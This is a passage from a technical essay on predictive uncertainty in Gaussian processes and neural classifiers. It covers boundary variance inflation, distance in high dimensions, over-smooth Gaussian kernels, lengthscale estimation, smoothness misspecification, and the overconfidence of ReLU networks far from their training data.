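This two-point example does satisfy the gradient condition, because the variance rises from x = 0 to the midpoint, falls back to zero at x = 1 and rises again outside the two points. With a third observation at x = 2, even this condition fails. The variance is then 0.0179 at x = 1.5 and 0.0181 at x = 1.55, so it rises as the input moves towards its nearest training point. The violation is tiny and confined to a short interval, so it would have little effect on a score computed from sampled inputs.

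Noise makes the variance depart further from distance to the nearest training point. Suppose that the noise variance is 1, equal to the prior variance, and that we measure once at x = 0 and a hundred times at x = 20. The variance is 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.23 at x = 20.5, half a lengthscale from the hundred measurements. It is higher at the input that coincides with a training point, which is reasonable because a single noisy measurement gives little information about the function. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) compares this variance to kernel density estimation, a method that estimates how densely the data lie around a point. The comparison seems arithmetically apt to me, because more nearby data lowers the variance, and distance to the closest example only partly reflects how much data is nearby.

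### Inflated variance at the edges of the input space

Having data on only one side raised the variance at x = 1.5, and this has practical effects when the inputs fill a bounded region. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, trace these effects to geometry. An interior input has correlated training points in every direction, but an input near the boundary has none outside the region. Its variance is therefore higher, on average, than that of an interior input with the same density of data around it. The effect grows with dimension because a corner of a D-dimensional cube has no neighbours across D faces.

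They studied it in Bayesian optimisation, where a Gaussian process guides the search for the maximum of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. A simple exploration rule is to measure next wherever the variance is greatest. On a two-dimensional test function, this rule selected a location within 0.05 of the edge of the unit square every time, whether the search began with 5, 10 or 25 well-spread observations. Random choice would do so about 16% of the time. A second rule measures where the predicted value plus two standard deviations is greatest. It selected a location that close to the edge in 48% of runs with 5 initial observations and in 15% with 25, when the predicted values had more influence on the choice.

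To test the explanation, the researchers extended the kernel with mirror images across the boundary, which artificially supplies the missing neighbours. This removed 7% of the excess boundary choices in two dimensions and 28% in six. The excess fell, as predicted, but most of it remained.

Under the model's assumptions, the higher variance near an edge is correct, since fewer observations constrain the function there. Bånkestad and colleagues call this inflation an artifact, and it is one for someone who wants informative measurements. High variance near an edge may therefore reflect the shape of the region as much as the distance to the nearest example.

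### The argument that distance-awareness is necessary

Liu and colleagues also argued that a classifier must be distance-aware for its uncertainty to be as good as possible in the worst case. They divide the input space into a training domain and everything outside it. Inside the domain, a model can learn from the training data how labels depend on inputs. They assume nothing about the labels outside it, so the worst case there is whichever labels make the model perform worst.

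It then needs a way to score predictions. Expected calibration error will not do, because a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies has perfect calibration. The argument uses a strictly proper scoring rule instead, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, …, p_K and the true class is j, the loss is

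1 − 2p_j + (p₁² + … + p_K²).

Outside the domain, the worst case is that the true class is the one with the smallest predicted probability. That probability is at most 1/K, and the squared probabilities sum to at least 1/K, so the worst-case loss is at least 1 − 1/K. Only the uniform prediction, which gives every class probability 1/K, reaches this minimum. With ten classes, its loss is 0.90, while a model that gives one class 98% and divides the rest equally has a worst-case loss of 1.96.

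The same answer holds for the logarithmic score and a wider family of scoring rules. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, had already established a general link of this kind: under regularity conditions, finding the worst-case optimum largely comes down to maximising a suitable form of entropy. The best overall prediction is then

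p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x in domain) + (1/K) · P(x outside domain),

where p_in is what the model learned from its data.

The argument so far proves that the model must determine whether x belongs to the training domain. The step from membership to distance is informal. Liu and colleagues write that estimating the probability of membership requires a good notion of the distance between x and the training data, but they don't prove this.

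Domain membership and distance from the training data are different properties. Suppose that every training photograph carries a camera's date stamp and that the domain consists of stamped photographs. A model could determine membership by looking for the stamp, without comparing the picture to any training example. A copy of a training photograph with the stamp erased would be outside the domain but very close to the original. The optimal prediction is uniform everywhere outside the domain, whether the input is near or far, because the worst case is equally bad throughout. Distance becomes useful when one has only a finite sample and must guess where the domain ends. Using it requires the additional assumption, often a sensible one, that inputs close to known members probably belong to the domain too.

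Distance enters directly if we assume that the true function and the model both have Lipschitz constant K and agree at the training points. They can then differ at x by at most 2K times the distance from x to the nearest training point. This assumption limits how the true function can behave away from the training data, whereas the minimax argument leaves it unrestricted there.

Liu and colleagues note that the uniform prediction is conservative, and that its optimality depends on adversarially chosen labels and on classes that differ entirely in meaning. If a classifier trained to recognize trucks is shown a pickup truck, a class it has never seen, leaning towards "truck" is sensible. They exclude such cases from their analysis. Many unfamiliar inputs are probably of this kind, so the theorem supports caution in high-stakes uses more than it supports a general rule of maximum uncertainty.

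### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

Every definition so far assumes that a distance has already been chosen. Liu and colleagues want a distance that reflects meaningful differences between inputs. For sentences, they suggest using similarity of meaning rather than the number of words one would have to edit.

For images, Euclidean distance between pixel values can be a poor measure of meaningful change. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.05, which a viewer would barely notice, moves the image by a distance of 19.4. Changing a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels to white moves it by only 17.3, even though the patch could cover the digit that distinguishes two speed limits. A model whose uncertainty followed pixel distance from the original image perfectly would be more uncertain about the brightened image than about the one with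 the digit covered.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that trained networks are too sensitive to task-irrelevant changes in their input and too invariant to relevant ones. They traced the excessive invariance partly to the standard training loss, which does not require a network to use all the relevant features if some of them are enough to classify the training data.

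Making a model insensitive to all small pixel changes can worsen the second fault. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand such changes were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to alterations that change an image's true label but not the model's prediction. Some of these alterations were within the small distance that the model had been trained to ignore, so no single radius in pixel space separates harmless changes from important ones.

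Liu and colleagues suggest that a feature map that neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much will usually preserve differences in meaning. But the condition can be stated for any input distance, and if one uses pixel distance, the features preserve pixel distance. The metric has to come from another source, such as knowledge of the task or a representation learned from other data.

### Distances in high dimensions

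Even under a well-chosen distance, inputs with many coordinates can all be nearly the same distance apart. If each input has D independent standard normal coordinates, the squared distance between two inputs is a sum of D terms, each with mean 2 and variance 8, so its mean is 2D and its standard deviation is √(8D). In 100 dimensions, the squared distance is about 200, give or take 28, and the distance is about 14, give or take 1. Among 1,000 training points, the nearest to a new input from the same distribution is typically about 11 away, not much closer than the average one. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) illustrates the same effect with 10,000 random points in a cube.

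A Gaussian kernel with l = 1 gives two such points a correlation of exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Every pair is effectively uncorrelated under the model, so the posterior variance is practically 1 at any new input, whether from the training distribution or far outside it.

A longer lengthscale fixes this, within limits. The table compares a typical pair of training inputs with a pair made up of a training input and an unfamiliar input. The unfamiliar input's coordinates have standard deviation 2 instead of 1, and its mean squared distance from the training input is 500.

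| Lengthscale in 100 dimensions | Correlation, familiar pair | Correlation, unfamiliar pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The middle row has the useful lengthscale, 10, which is the square root of the dimension, 100. Typical distances grow as √D, so a lengthscale proportional to √D keeps typical correlations the same in any dimension. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) builds this scaling into the prior distribution for the lengthscale. Doumont and colleagues point out that if the lengthscale grows faster than √D, the rescaled distances shrink to zero as D increases and the model's prior concentrates on constant functions. The bottom row shows the beginning of this effect.

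Users commonly fit the lengthscale by maximising the likelihood, but in high dimensions this can fail to correct a bad initial value. If all correlations are practically zero, a slightly longer lengthscale leaves them practically zero, so the likelihood is flat and the optimiser has no slope to follow. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) avoids the problem by starting the search at a multiple of √D. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) likewise found that vanishing gradients from poor initial values play a major role in the failures of high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation. They also found that maximum likelihood is enough for state-of-the-art results once one deals with the vanishing gradients.

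The square-root rule assumes that the coordinates vary roughly independently and by similar amounts. If only 5 of the 100 coordinates vary much, the typical squared distance is about 10 instead of 200. A lengthscale of 10 then gives a typical pair a correlation of 0.95, and the model treats almost every input as close to its data.

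## Kernels that are too smooth: low variance far from the data

If enough observations accumulate in one small part of a region, the posterior variance under a Gaussian kernel falls towards zero throughout the region, including places far from every observation. This problem occurs with any fixed lengthscale.

### The no-empty-ball property

In *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, Vazquez and Bect (2007) named the no-empty-ball property, which rules out posterior variance shrinking to zero away from the data. A kernel has this property if, for every sequence of training inputs and every input x, the posterior variance at x tends to zero exactly when training inputs come arbitrarily close to x. So if some ball around x never receives any data, the variance at x stays above a positive number.

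Every continuous kernel satisfies half of this definition. With a zero prior mean and noise-free data, the posterior variance V(x) is the smallest mean squared error that any weighted sum of the observations can achieve. It therefore cannot exceed the error from using a single observation at xᵢ as the prediction:

V(x) ≤ k(x, x) + k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − 2k(x, xᵢ).

The right-hand side goes to zero as xᵢ approaches x, so nearby data are always enough to bring the variance at x to zero. Vazquez and Bect proved that nearby data are also necessary if the spectral density decays no faster than some polynomial, as it does for every Matérn kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, they proved in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (2009) that the variance tends to zero at every point of the space once the training inputs become dense in some ball, however small.

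### A bound that ignores where the data lie

That result gives no indication of how many observations it takes. Karvonen and Oates supply a number for one-dimensional inputs. For noise-free observations at any n distinct points between a and b, the Gaussian kernel gives

V(x) ≤ 2 · (√2 (b − a)/l)^(2n) / n!

at every x between a and b. The bound contains the length of the interval but no distance from x to the data.

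The proof starts from another way of writing the variance:

V(x) = min over weights u of max over ‖h‖ ≤ 1 of ( h(x) − Σ uᵢ h(xᵢ) )².

Here h ranges over the functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's Hilbert space, so V(x) is the squared error of the best weighted sum on the worst such function. Any particular choice of weights gives an upper bound. Karvonen and Oates choose the weights that correspond to drawing a polynomial of degree n − 1 through the n values and reading it off at x. By a classical formula, the error of this polynomial is at most

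(largest n-th derivative of h) · (b − a)ⁿ / n!.

For the Gaussian kernel, the n-th derivative of h is at most l^(−n) · √((2n)!/(2ⁿ n!)). The squared error is therefore at most ((b − a)/l)^(2n) · (2n)!/(2ⁿ (n!)³). Since (2n)!/(n!)² is at most 4ⁿ, the theorem's bound follows, even without its leading factor of 2. The derivatives can grow quickly with n, but the factorials in the denominator grow faster.

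On an interval of length 2 with l = 2, the bound equals 2 · 2ⁿ/n!, which is 0.53 for five observations, 0.0006 for ten and 9 × 10⁻¹³ for twenty, even if all of them lie in the leftmost hundredth of the interval. The bound is much weaker on longer intervals. On an interval four lengthscales long, it equals 2 · 32ⁿ/n! and stays above 1, the prior variance, until n = 85.

The true variance can be far below the bound. One can calculate it exactly for observations packed tightly around a single point, using a series for the Gaussian kernel that Karvonen and Oates also give:

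k(x, y) = Σ ψ_p(x) ψ_p(y), with ψ_p(x) = x^p e^(−x²/(2l²)) / (l^p √(p!)) for p = 0, 1, 2, …

As n noise-free observations close in on 0, they reveal the function's value there and its first n − 1 derivatives. This fixes the contribution of the first n terms of the series and leaves the rest unknown. At a distance d from the cluster, the variance is then

V = e^(−d²/l²) · Σ (d²/l²)^p / p!, summed over p ≥ n.

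This is the probability that a Poisson random variable with mean d²/l² is at least n. For n = 1 it equals 1 − exp(−d²/l²), the formula for a single training point. At one lengthscale from the cluster, the probability is 0.004 for five observations and 10⁻⁷ for ten. These values are about 150 and 5,000 times smaller, respectively, than the theorem's bounds.

### Distant inputs and accumulating data

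The cluster formula reconciles these theorems with the common statement that the variance of a Gaussian process returns to the prior variance far from the data. The table gives the variance at several distances from a tight cluster, for a prior variance of 1.

| Distance from the cluster | 1 observation | 5 observations | 20 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 l | 0.63 | 0.004 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ |
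| 3 l | 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| 6 l | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 l | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 30 l | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance rises to 1 as the input moves away from a fixed set of data (down each column) and falls to zero as data are added with the input fixed (along each row). The change from low to high variance happens at a distance of roughly l√n, so with a hundred observations at practically one location, the variance stays low up to almost ten lengthscales away.

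By contrast, when the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 is used on noise-free data in one dimension, predictions beyond the last observation depend only on that observation. Earlier observations therefore do not lower the variance there, which is the same as with a single training point (0.86 at one lengthscale).

In every column of the table, the exact variance increases with distance, so the Gaussian kernel meets the gradient condition for distance-awareness here. With twenty observations, the variance rises by a factor of more than 10¹⁵ between one lengthscale and three. But even though the variance ranks inputs correctly by distance, the error bars can still be too narrow, because a variance of 0.001 three lengthscales from all the data is far too small if the true function is less smooth than the model assumes.

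### Grids, experiments and noisy data

For inputs with d coordinates, Karvonen and Oates prove a similar bound when the training inputs include a grid with m values along each axis. The variance at any point of a cube with side b − a is then at most

2d · (√2 (b − a)/l)^(2m) / m!.

In one experiment, a grid of noise-free observations covered the square [1, 2]², a corner of the larger square [−2, 2]² over which the variance was plotted, with l = 2. Under the Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2, the variance rose quickly outside the small square. Under the Gaussian kernel, it was practically zero over all of [0, 1]², which contained no data except possibly at the corner (1, 1), and it remained much smaller than the Matérn variances elsewhere. Adding observations to the small square lowered the Gaussian kernel's variance over the whole larger square.

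The bound for this region is 4 · 8^m/m!, which first falls below 1 at m = 21, where there are 441 observations. The true variance can again become small with far fewer observations. If we squeeze a 10 by 10 grid of points into the corner at (2, 2), the cluster formula gives a variance of 0.016 at the opposite corner, 2.8 lengthscales away.

The grid theorem is of little practical use in high dimensions. With 20 input coordinates, a grid with only m = 2 values per axis requires more than a million observations, and m = 2 is too small for the factorial to help unless the lengthscale is much longer than the region.

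Noise slows the decline in variance but does not prevent it. Karvonen and Oates prove that if noisy observations become dense in any open region, the variance still tends to zero on every bounded set. They approximate the value at x by a weighted sum of noise-free values inside the region, then replace each of those values with the average of L nearby observations, which divides the contribution of the noise by L. With enough data, L can be arbitrarily large.

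This theorem gives no rate, and the required L can be very large. For example, if a polynomial is fitted through values at five evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 and extrapolated to x = 2, the weights on the values are 35, −160, 280, −224 and 70. Their squares sum to 160,301, so the noise variance in the prediction is 160,301 times that of a single observation. It would take about 160,000 observations near each of the five points to reduce it to the variance of one observation. A Gaussian process would use smaller weights and have more approximation error, but the example shows why realistic noise makes the Gaussian kernel much less overconfident.

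### Analytic functions and the spectral density

The variance can stay low far from the data because functions drawn from a process with the Gaussian kernel are analytic, so observations that fill a small interval determine the rest of the function. Under this model, a record over an arbitrarily short period would be enough to predict the entire future perfectly. Mathematicians have known this since Kolmogorov and Wiener's work on prediction in the 1940s, and Stein used it in 1999 to argue against the Gaussian kernel.

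Yarotsky (2012), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, proved a stronger one-dimensional result for every stationary kernel whose spectral density decays at least exponentially. The values of the process at any infinite set of points in a bounded interval determine it on the whole interval. The points must cluster around some point, and the polynomial argument determines the process within a certain distance of it. The values there then determine the process on the next stretch, and repeating this step covers the interval.

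For Matérn kernels, Karvonen and Oates prove a bound in the other direction. If δ is the distance from x to the nearest training input and is at most 1, then

V(x) ≥ C δ^(2ν),

where C does not depend on x, the noise or the training inputs. The proof uses the same formula for the variance as before, but fixes a function h instead of the weights. They choose a smooth bump centred at x that is zero at distances of δ or more. Since the bump is zero at every training input, every weighted sum of the observations predicts 0 at x, and the error is the height of the bump. Narrower bumps have larger norms, which produces the factor δ^(2ν). The argument fails for the Gaussian kernel because its Hilbert space contains only analytic functions, and an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

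The lower bound becomes weaker as ν grows. At δ = 0.1, the factor δ^(2ν) is 0.1 for ν = 1/2, 0.001 for ν = 3/2 and 0.00001 for ν = 5/2. The no-empty-ball property guarantees only that the variance stays positive, so a very smooth Matérn kernel can still be overconfident near its data.

Infinite differentiability does not determine whether a kernel is too smooth. Karvonen and Oates introduce Gevrey kernels, which are infinitely differentiable but not analytic. Their spectral density is proportional to exp(−ρω^η) for some η between 0 and 1, where ω is the size of the frequency. Inverse multiquadric kernels, (1 + r²/l²)^(−β/2), are only just analytic, since their spectral density decays approximately as exp(−lω).

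| Kernel | Decay of the spectral density | Derivatives | Analytic | Needs nearby data for the variance to vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn | ω^(−(2ν + d)) | finitely many | no | yes |
| Gevrey, 0 < η < 1 | exp(−ρω^η) | any order | no | yes |
| Inverse multiquadric | about exp(−lω) | any order | yes | no |
| Gaussian | exp(−l²ω²/2) | any order | yes | no |

The variance under a Gevrey kernel is at least C exp(−c δ^(−κ)) for small δ, where the constants are positive and do not depend on the data. This lower bound is very small. If c = C = 1 and κ = 2, for instance, it is 0.02 at δ = 0.5 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at δ = 0.1.

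The last column of the table concerns unlimited data, and results for small samples can differ. Karvonen and Oates placed four observations in the left half of the unit interval and set l = 0.3. In the empty right half, an inverse multiquadric kernel gave a much larger variance than the Gaussian kernel, although both are analytic. So did the Gevrey kernel with η = 2/3, the main case with a usable formula.

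A graph of the kernel also can't always show whether the variance at a point can approach zero without nearby data. Vazquez and Bect's condition covers exp(−r^s) for every s below 2. The curves exp(−r^1.99) and exp(−r²) never differ by more than 0.002, yet only exp(−r^1.99) has the no-empty-ball property. This is because the kernels behave differently at very small r, which determines how their spectral densities decay. Vazquez and Bect left the exact condition for the property as an open problem.

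### A search that stops exploring

Vazquez and Bect needed the no-empty-ball property to study expected improvement, a rule for Bayesian optimisation that next evaluates the input with the greatest expected gain over the best value so far. They proved that if the kernel has this property and the function belongs to the kernel's Hilbert space, the search eventually comes arbitrarily close to every input, including the optimum.

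Yarotsky showed how this can fail under the Gaussian kernel. He minimised f(x) = −exp(−x²) between −1 and 1 using the kernel exp(−x²), starting at the minimum, x = 0. The rule then chose −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036, and by the tenth evaluation it had come within 10⁻⁴³ of 0. He proved that the evaluation points converge to 0, so they leave whole intervals unexplored. Another infinitely differentiable function could have the same values at every evaluated point but a deeper minimum in one of those intervals, and the search would miss it.

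Yarotsky notes that his example is one-dimensional, that many real searches end before this behaviour matters, and that occasionally evaluating points from a fixed sequence that fills the region restores convergence. He still recommends a rougher kernel, such as a Matérn, for general use.

### Estimating the lengthscale

Karvonen and Oates argue that a fitted lengthscale that shrinks as observations accumulate cannot keep the variance high far from the data. They let the lengthscale l shrink roughly as 2.3(b − a)/√n, which slows the decline of the variance from a factorial rate to a polynomial one. But the variance still declines across the whole interval, wherever the observations are. They conclude that any lengthscale that gives a modest rate of decline near the data gives the same rate everywhere.

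The cluster formula suggests to me that this conclusion is too strong. If l = c/√n, the Poisson mean becomes n d²/c². As n grows, the variance then tends to 0 at distances below c and to 1 at distances above c. A lengthscale that shrinks at this rate can therefore confine low variance to a fixed radius. In Karvonen and Oates's example, c is 2.3 times the length of the interval, so the radius covers the whole interval.

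However, the usual estimators do not shrink the lengthscale like this when the function is smooth. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (Pramanick and Karvonen, 2026) studied noise-free observations of a fixed function between −1 and 1. If the function belongs to the Hilbert space of the Gaussian kernel with lengthscale l, the maximum-likelihood estimate is at least l in the limit of many observations. The estimate from leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores predictions of each observation from the others, is at least l/4. For functions that contain no frequencies above some cutoff, both estimates grow without bound as the number of observations n increases, at least in proportion to √(log n).

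These results hold wherever the observations are placed, even if they leave most of the interval empty. The guaranteed growth is slow, since √(log n) increases by a factor of only 1.7 between a hundred observations and a million. Pramanick and Karvonen used sums of Gaussian bumps, with 10 to 100 observations, to test the result for functions in the Hilbert space. Both estimates approached √2 times the width of the narrowest bump, which suggests that the factor of 1/4 for cross-validation is an artifact of the proof.

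For functions this smooth, low variance far from the data is often justified. If f belongs to the Hilbert space, the prediction error at x is at most ‖f‖ times the posterior standard deviation. Low variance is misleading when a function looks smooth at the training inputs but behaves differently elsewhere. Suppose we add a bump to f in an interval without observations. The data stay the same, so every estimator returns the same lengthscale, and the variance at the bump stays close to zero. A Matérn kernel would not make the bump detectable from the data either, but the Matérn variance at the bump's centre cannot fall below C δ^(2ν).

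Fitting the amplitude s does not solve this problem, because s scales the variance equally at every input. One could let the lengthscale vary across inputs, but Karvonen and Oates warn that such models have their own complications.

### Ill-conditioning and added noise

Very low variance also causes numerical trouble. Computing the posterior requires solving a linear system with the matrix C of kernel values. The condition number of C, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, indicates how much solving the system can amplify rounding errors. Karvonen and Oates prove that, for noise-free data, the condition number is at least the prior variance divided by the posterior variance at any one training input given the others. C is therefore almost singular when the model can predict one observation almost perfectly from the others.

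For 21 points in an interval of length 1, with l = 2, Pramanick and Karvonen's bound on the condition number is 1.28 × 10²⁴. Double-precision arithmetic can handle condition numbers up to about 10¹⁶, and in their experiment eight evenly spaced points exceeded that limit. They used numbers with up to 1,408 binary digits for their experiments, compared with 53 in double precision.

Software usually avoids the difficulty by adding a small number σ², called a nugget, to the diagonal of C. The default is 10⁻⁸ in GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch. The condition number is then at most (n + σ²)/σ², or about 10⁹ for a thousand observations and σ² = 10⁻⁶. Adding a nugget is mathematically the same as assuming noise of variance σ², so it also changes the model's uncertainty. For example, if the observations nearly coincide, even a tiny nugget prevents the model from inferring derivatives from them, and the variance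 at distance d returns to about 1 − exp(−d²/l²).

The nugget can therefore unintentionally increase the model's uncertainty. But the theorem for noisy data still applies when the observations fill a region. Karvonen and Oates also object on principle to adding noise merely to make an arbitrarily chosen kernel computable, since one could have chosen a kernel that needs less added noise.

### Data on lines and curves

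With two or more input coordinates, an infinite set of observations can leave the variance positive elsewhere, even under the Gaussian kernel. Karvonen and Oates prove that this happens whenever all training inputs satisfy one polynomial equation P(x) = 0, as points on a line or a circle do. The function exp(−‖x‖²/(2l²)) · P(x) then belongs to the Hilbert space and equals zero at every training input. Adding this function to another leaves the values at the training inputs unchanged, so the observations cannot determine the value at any x where P(x) is not zero.

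As noise-free observations fill any segment of a line in the plane, the variance at distance h from the line tends to 1 − exp(−h²/l²), regardless of position along the line. At one lengthscale from the line, this limit is 0.63, and more observations on the line cannot bring the variance below it. On the line itself, the variance tends to zero, even far beyond the segment.

Data sets with many correlated inputs often lie close to a surface of lower dimension, so a similar effect may keep the variance from vanishing for them. But the theorem requires the inputs to lie exactly on the surface, and Karvonen and Oates suspect, but have not proved, that the variance vanishes for almost any other arrangement.

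### When the Gaussian kernel is defensible

Karvonen and Oates accept that the Gaussian kernel often works well, but they object to using it as a default, as popular packages such as GPy and scikit-learn do. They think the kernel is defensible when there are compelling reasons to believe that the unknown function is extremely smooth, though they suggest that an inverse multiquadric or Gevrey kernel may be safer even then. They also think it is far less dangerous with noisy data than with exact data.

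Some of its advantages have nothing to do with uncertainty. The formula is simple, many integrals involving it have closed forms, and it is the only common kernel that depends on Euclidean distance and also splits into a product over the coordinates. In support vector machines, which classify without using a posterior variance, it achieves nearly optimal learning rates across a range of smoothness levels with a suitable lengthscale. Every commonly used kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so this ability, though often cited in favour of this kernel, is not a reason to prefer it.

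They recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or ν = 5/2 as a default. I find this convincing for noise-free data with gaps, where the theorems apply directly. For noisy data in many dimensions, the argument relies more on analytic functions being implausible than on any demonstrated collapse of the variance.

### Assuming the wrong smoothness

A Matérn kernel can also be smoother than the function it models. Salatovic, Teckentrup and Krumscheid (2026), in *Multilevel Gaussian Processes with Applications to Inverse Problems*, set out how this affects the variance. They measure smoothness by the number of derivatives whose squares have a finite integral, extended to fractional values. Let τ = ν + d/2 be this number for functions in the kernel's Hilbert space, and let τ_f be the number for the true function. For N noise-free observations spread evenly over a region, and τ_f below τ, the averages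 over the region satisfy the following bounds, up to constants:

prediction error: N^(−τ_f/d),

posterior standard deviation: N^(−τ/d + 1/2).

Suppose a one-dimensional function has τ_f = 1 and the kernel has ν = 5/2, so that τ = 3. Going from 10 observations to 100 lowers the bound on the error by a factor of 10 and the bound on the standard deviation by a factor of 316, so the error bars can shrink much faster than the errors.

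Fitting the amplitude s by maximum likelihood largely corrects the low variance. In the example, the bound on the estimated amplitude grows as N^1.5. Multiplying this bound by the standard deviation gives N^(−1), the same rate as the prediction error. The correction is not guaranteed to work across a large gap in the data, because it needs observations throughout the region to estimate how rough the function is.

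Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, separates the error into two parts. If a model with the wrong kernel uses prediction weights λ and the correct kernel would give λ*, the true mean squared error is

(smallest possible error) + (λ − λ*)ᵀ Σ (λ − λ*),

where Σ is the true covariance matrix of the observations. The added term is never negative, and the variance that the model reports does not include it.

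Even with two observations, the predictive variance can be far below the true mean squared error. Suppose the true process has a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, but the analyst assumes a Gaussian kernel, both with l = 1 and prior variance 1. After noise-free observations at 0 and 0.5, the analyst computes a variance of 0.09 at x = 1. The true mean squared error of the analyst's prediction there is 1.26, compared with 0.63 for the correct model. Ignoring the data and predicting the prior mean would have been better, with an error of 1. The Gaussian kernel gives the observations weights of −0.78 and 1.57, which extends a slope that the true process does not have.

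Rivera notes that the likelihood can be almost flat in ν when the observations are noisy, which makes ν hard to estimate, and many users simply fix it. He proposes correcting the variance instead, by computing a diagnostic of misspecification at the observed inputs and extrapolating it to new ones. In simulations the corrected variance generally did better than four alternatives, and its advantage grew with the error in the assumed smoothness. It can make the intervals too wide when the kernel is right.

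## Why ordinary classifiers stay confident far from their data

A Gaussian process with a common stationary kernel eventually returns to its prior as inputs move far from a fixed data set. An ordinary neural classifier does not tend to do this, because its linear output layer measures where an input lies relative to the boundaries between classes, not how far it is from the training data.

With two classes, let z = w·φ(x) + b be the difference between their scores. The confidence is σ(|z|), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The boundary is the set of feature vectors where z = 0, and the distance from φ(x) to it is |z|/‖w‖.

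Suppose a classifier has two features, w = (2, 0) and b = 0, and the training data for the two classes lie close to (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Its confidence is 98.2% at (2, 0). It is also 98.2% at (2, 100), which is far from all the training data, and practically 100% at (100, 0). Confidence is near 50% only along the boundary, both in the gap between the classes and a thousand units above it.

### A ray ends in one linear region

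Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this observation into a theorem about whole networks. A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we fix which units are active, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the network:

f(x) = Vx + a,

with one row v_k of V and one number a_k for each class k. The inputs that share a pattern of active units lie in a convex region with flat sides, and V and a are constant there. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are linear, and leaky ReLU and max pooling are piecewise linear, so the argument covers them too.

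Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves outward along a ray from the origin. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. With finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class k is α v_k·x + a_k, a straight line in α. If class m has the steepest line, its probability is

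1 / (1 + Σ exp( −α (v_m − v_k)·x + a_k − a_m )), summed over k ≠ m.

Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the leading class's probability tends to 1. Suppose ten classes start with equal scores, and the leading score gains 0.1 on each of the others per unit of distance. The leading class's probability is 23% after 10 units, 94% after 50 and 99.96% after 100. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all scores by a constant T, so the classifier still reaches these probabilities, but at T times the distance.

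The theorem has three conditions. Inputs must be able to grow without limit, the direction must not be one of the exceptional ones in which two classes tie, and no two rows of V may be identical in the final region. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak for trained networks. It is not vacuous, though. The small ReLU network

h(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

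is a triangular bump that equals zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. A classifier with scores h(x) and −h(x) gives both classes exactly 50% everywhere outside that interval, because both rows of V are zero there. ReLU networks that lose their confidence far away therefore exist, but ordinary training has no reason to find them, and Hein and colleagues left open how one could enforce such cancellation.

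Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. The researchers therefore tested images of random noise, multiplying them by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then projected the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values. Each of the four networks tested still assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of these images, so overconfidence also occurs within the valid range.

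They also trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images and on the worst small perturbations of those images. The median factor rose to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits, but it stayed finite, as the theorem requires. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, was 76.4% with or without this training.

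Radial basis function networks avoid this problem. Each score is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) centred on the training inputs x_i, so all scores tend to zero far from the data and the class probabilities become equal. Hein and colleagues give a distance beyond which the probabilities are nearly equal. For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and absolute weight differences that sum to at most 10 for any two classes, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 when x is more than 2.2 from the nearest training input.

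### Smooth activation functions

Overconfidence far from the data does not depend on the corners of ReLU. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that a single-input network with tanh, an analytic activation function, converges exponentially fast to a constant as the input grows. The input to each first-layer unit grows linearly, so the unit's output approaches −1 or 1. The next layer then receives a constant plus an exponentially small remainder, as does each later layer up to the scores. The same argument applies along any ray in a higher-dimensional input space.

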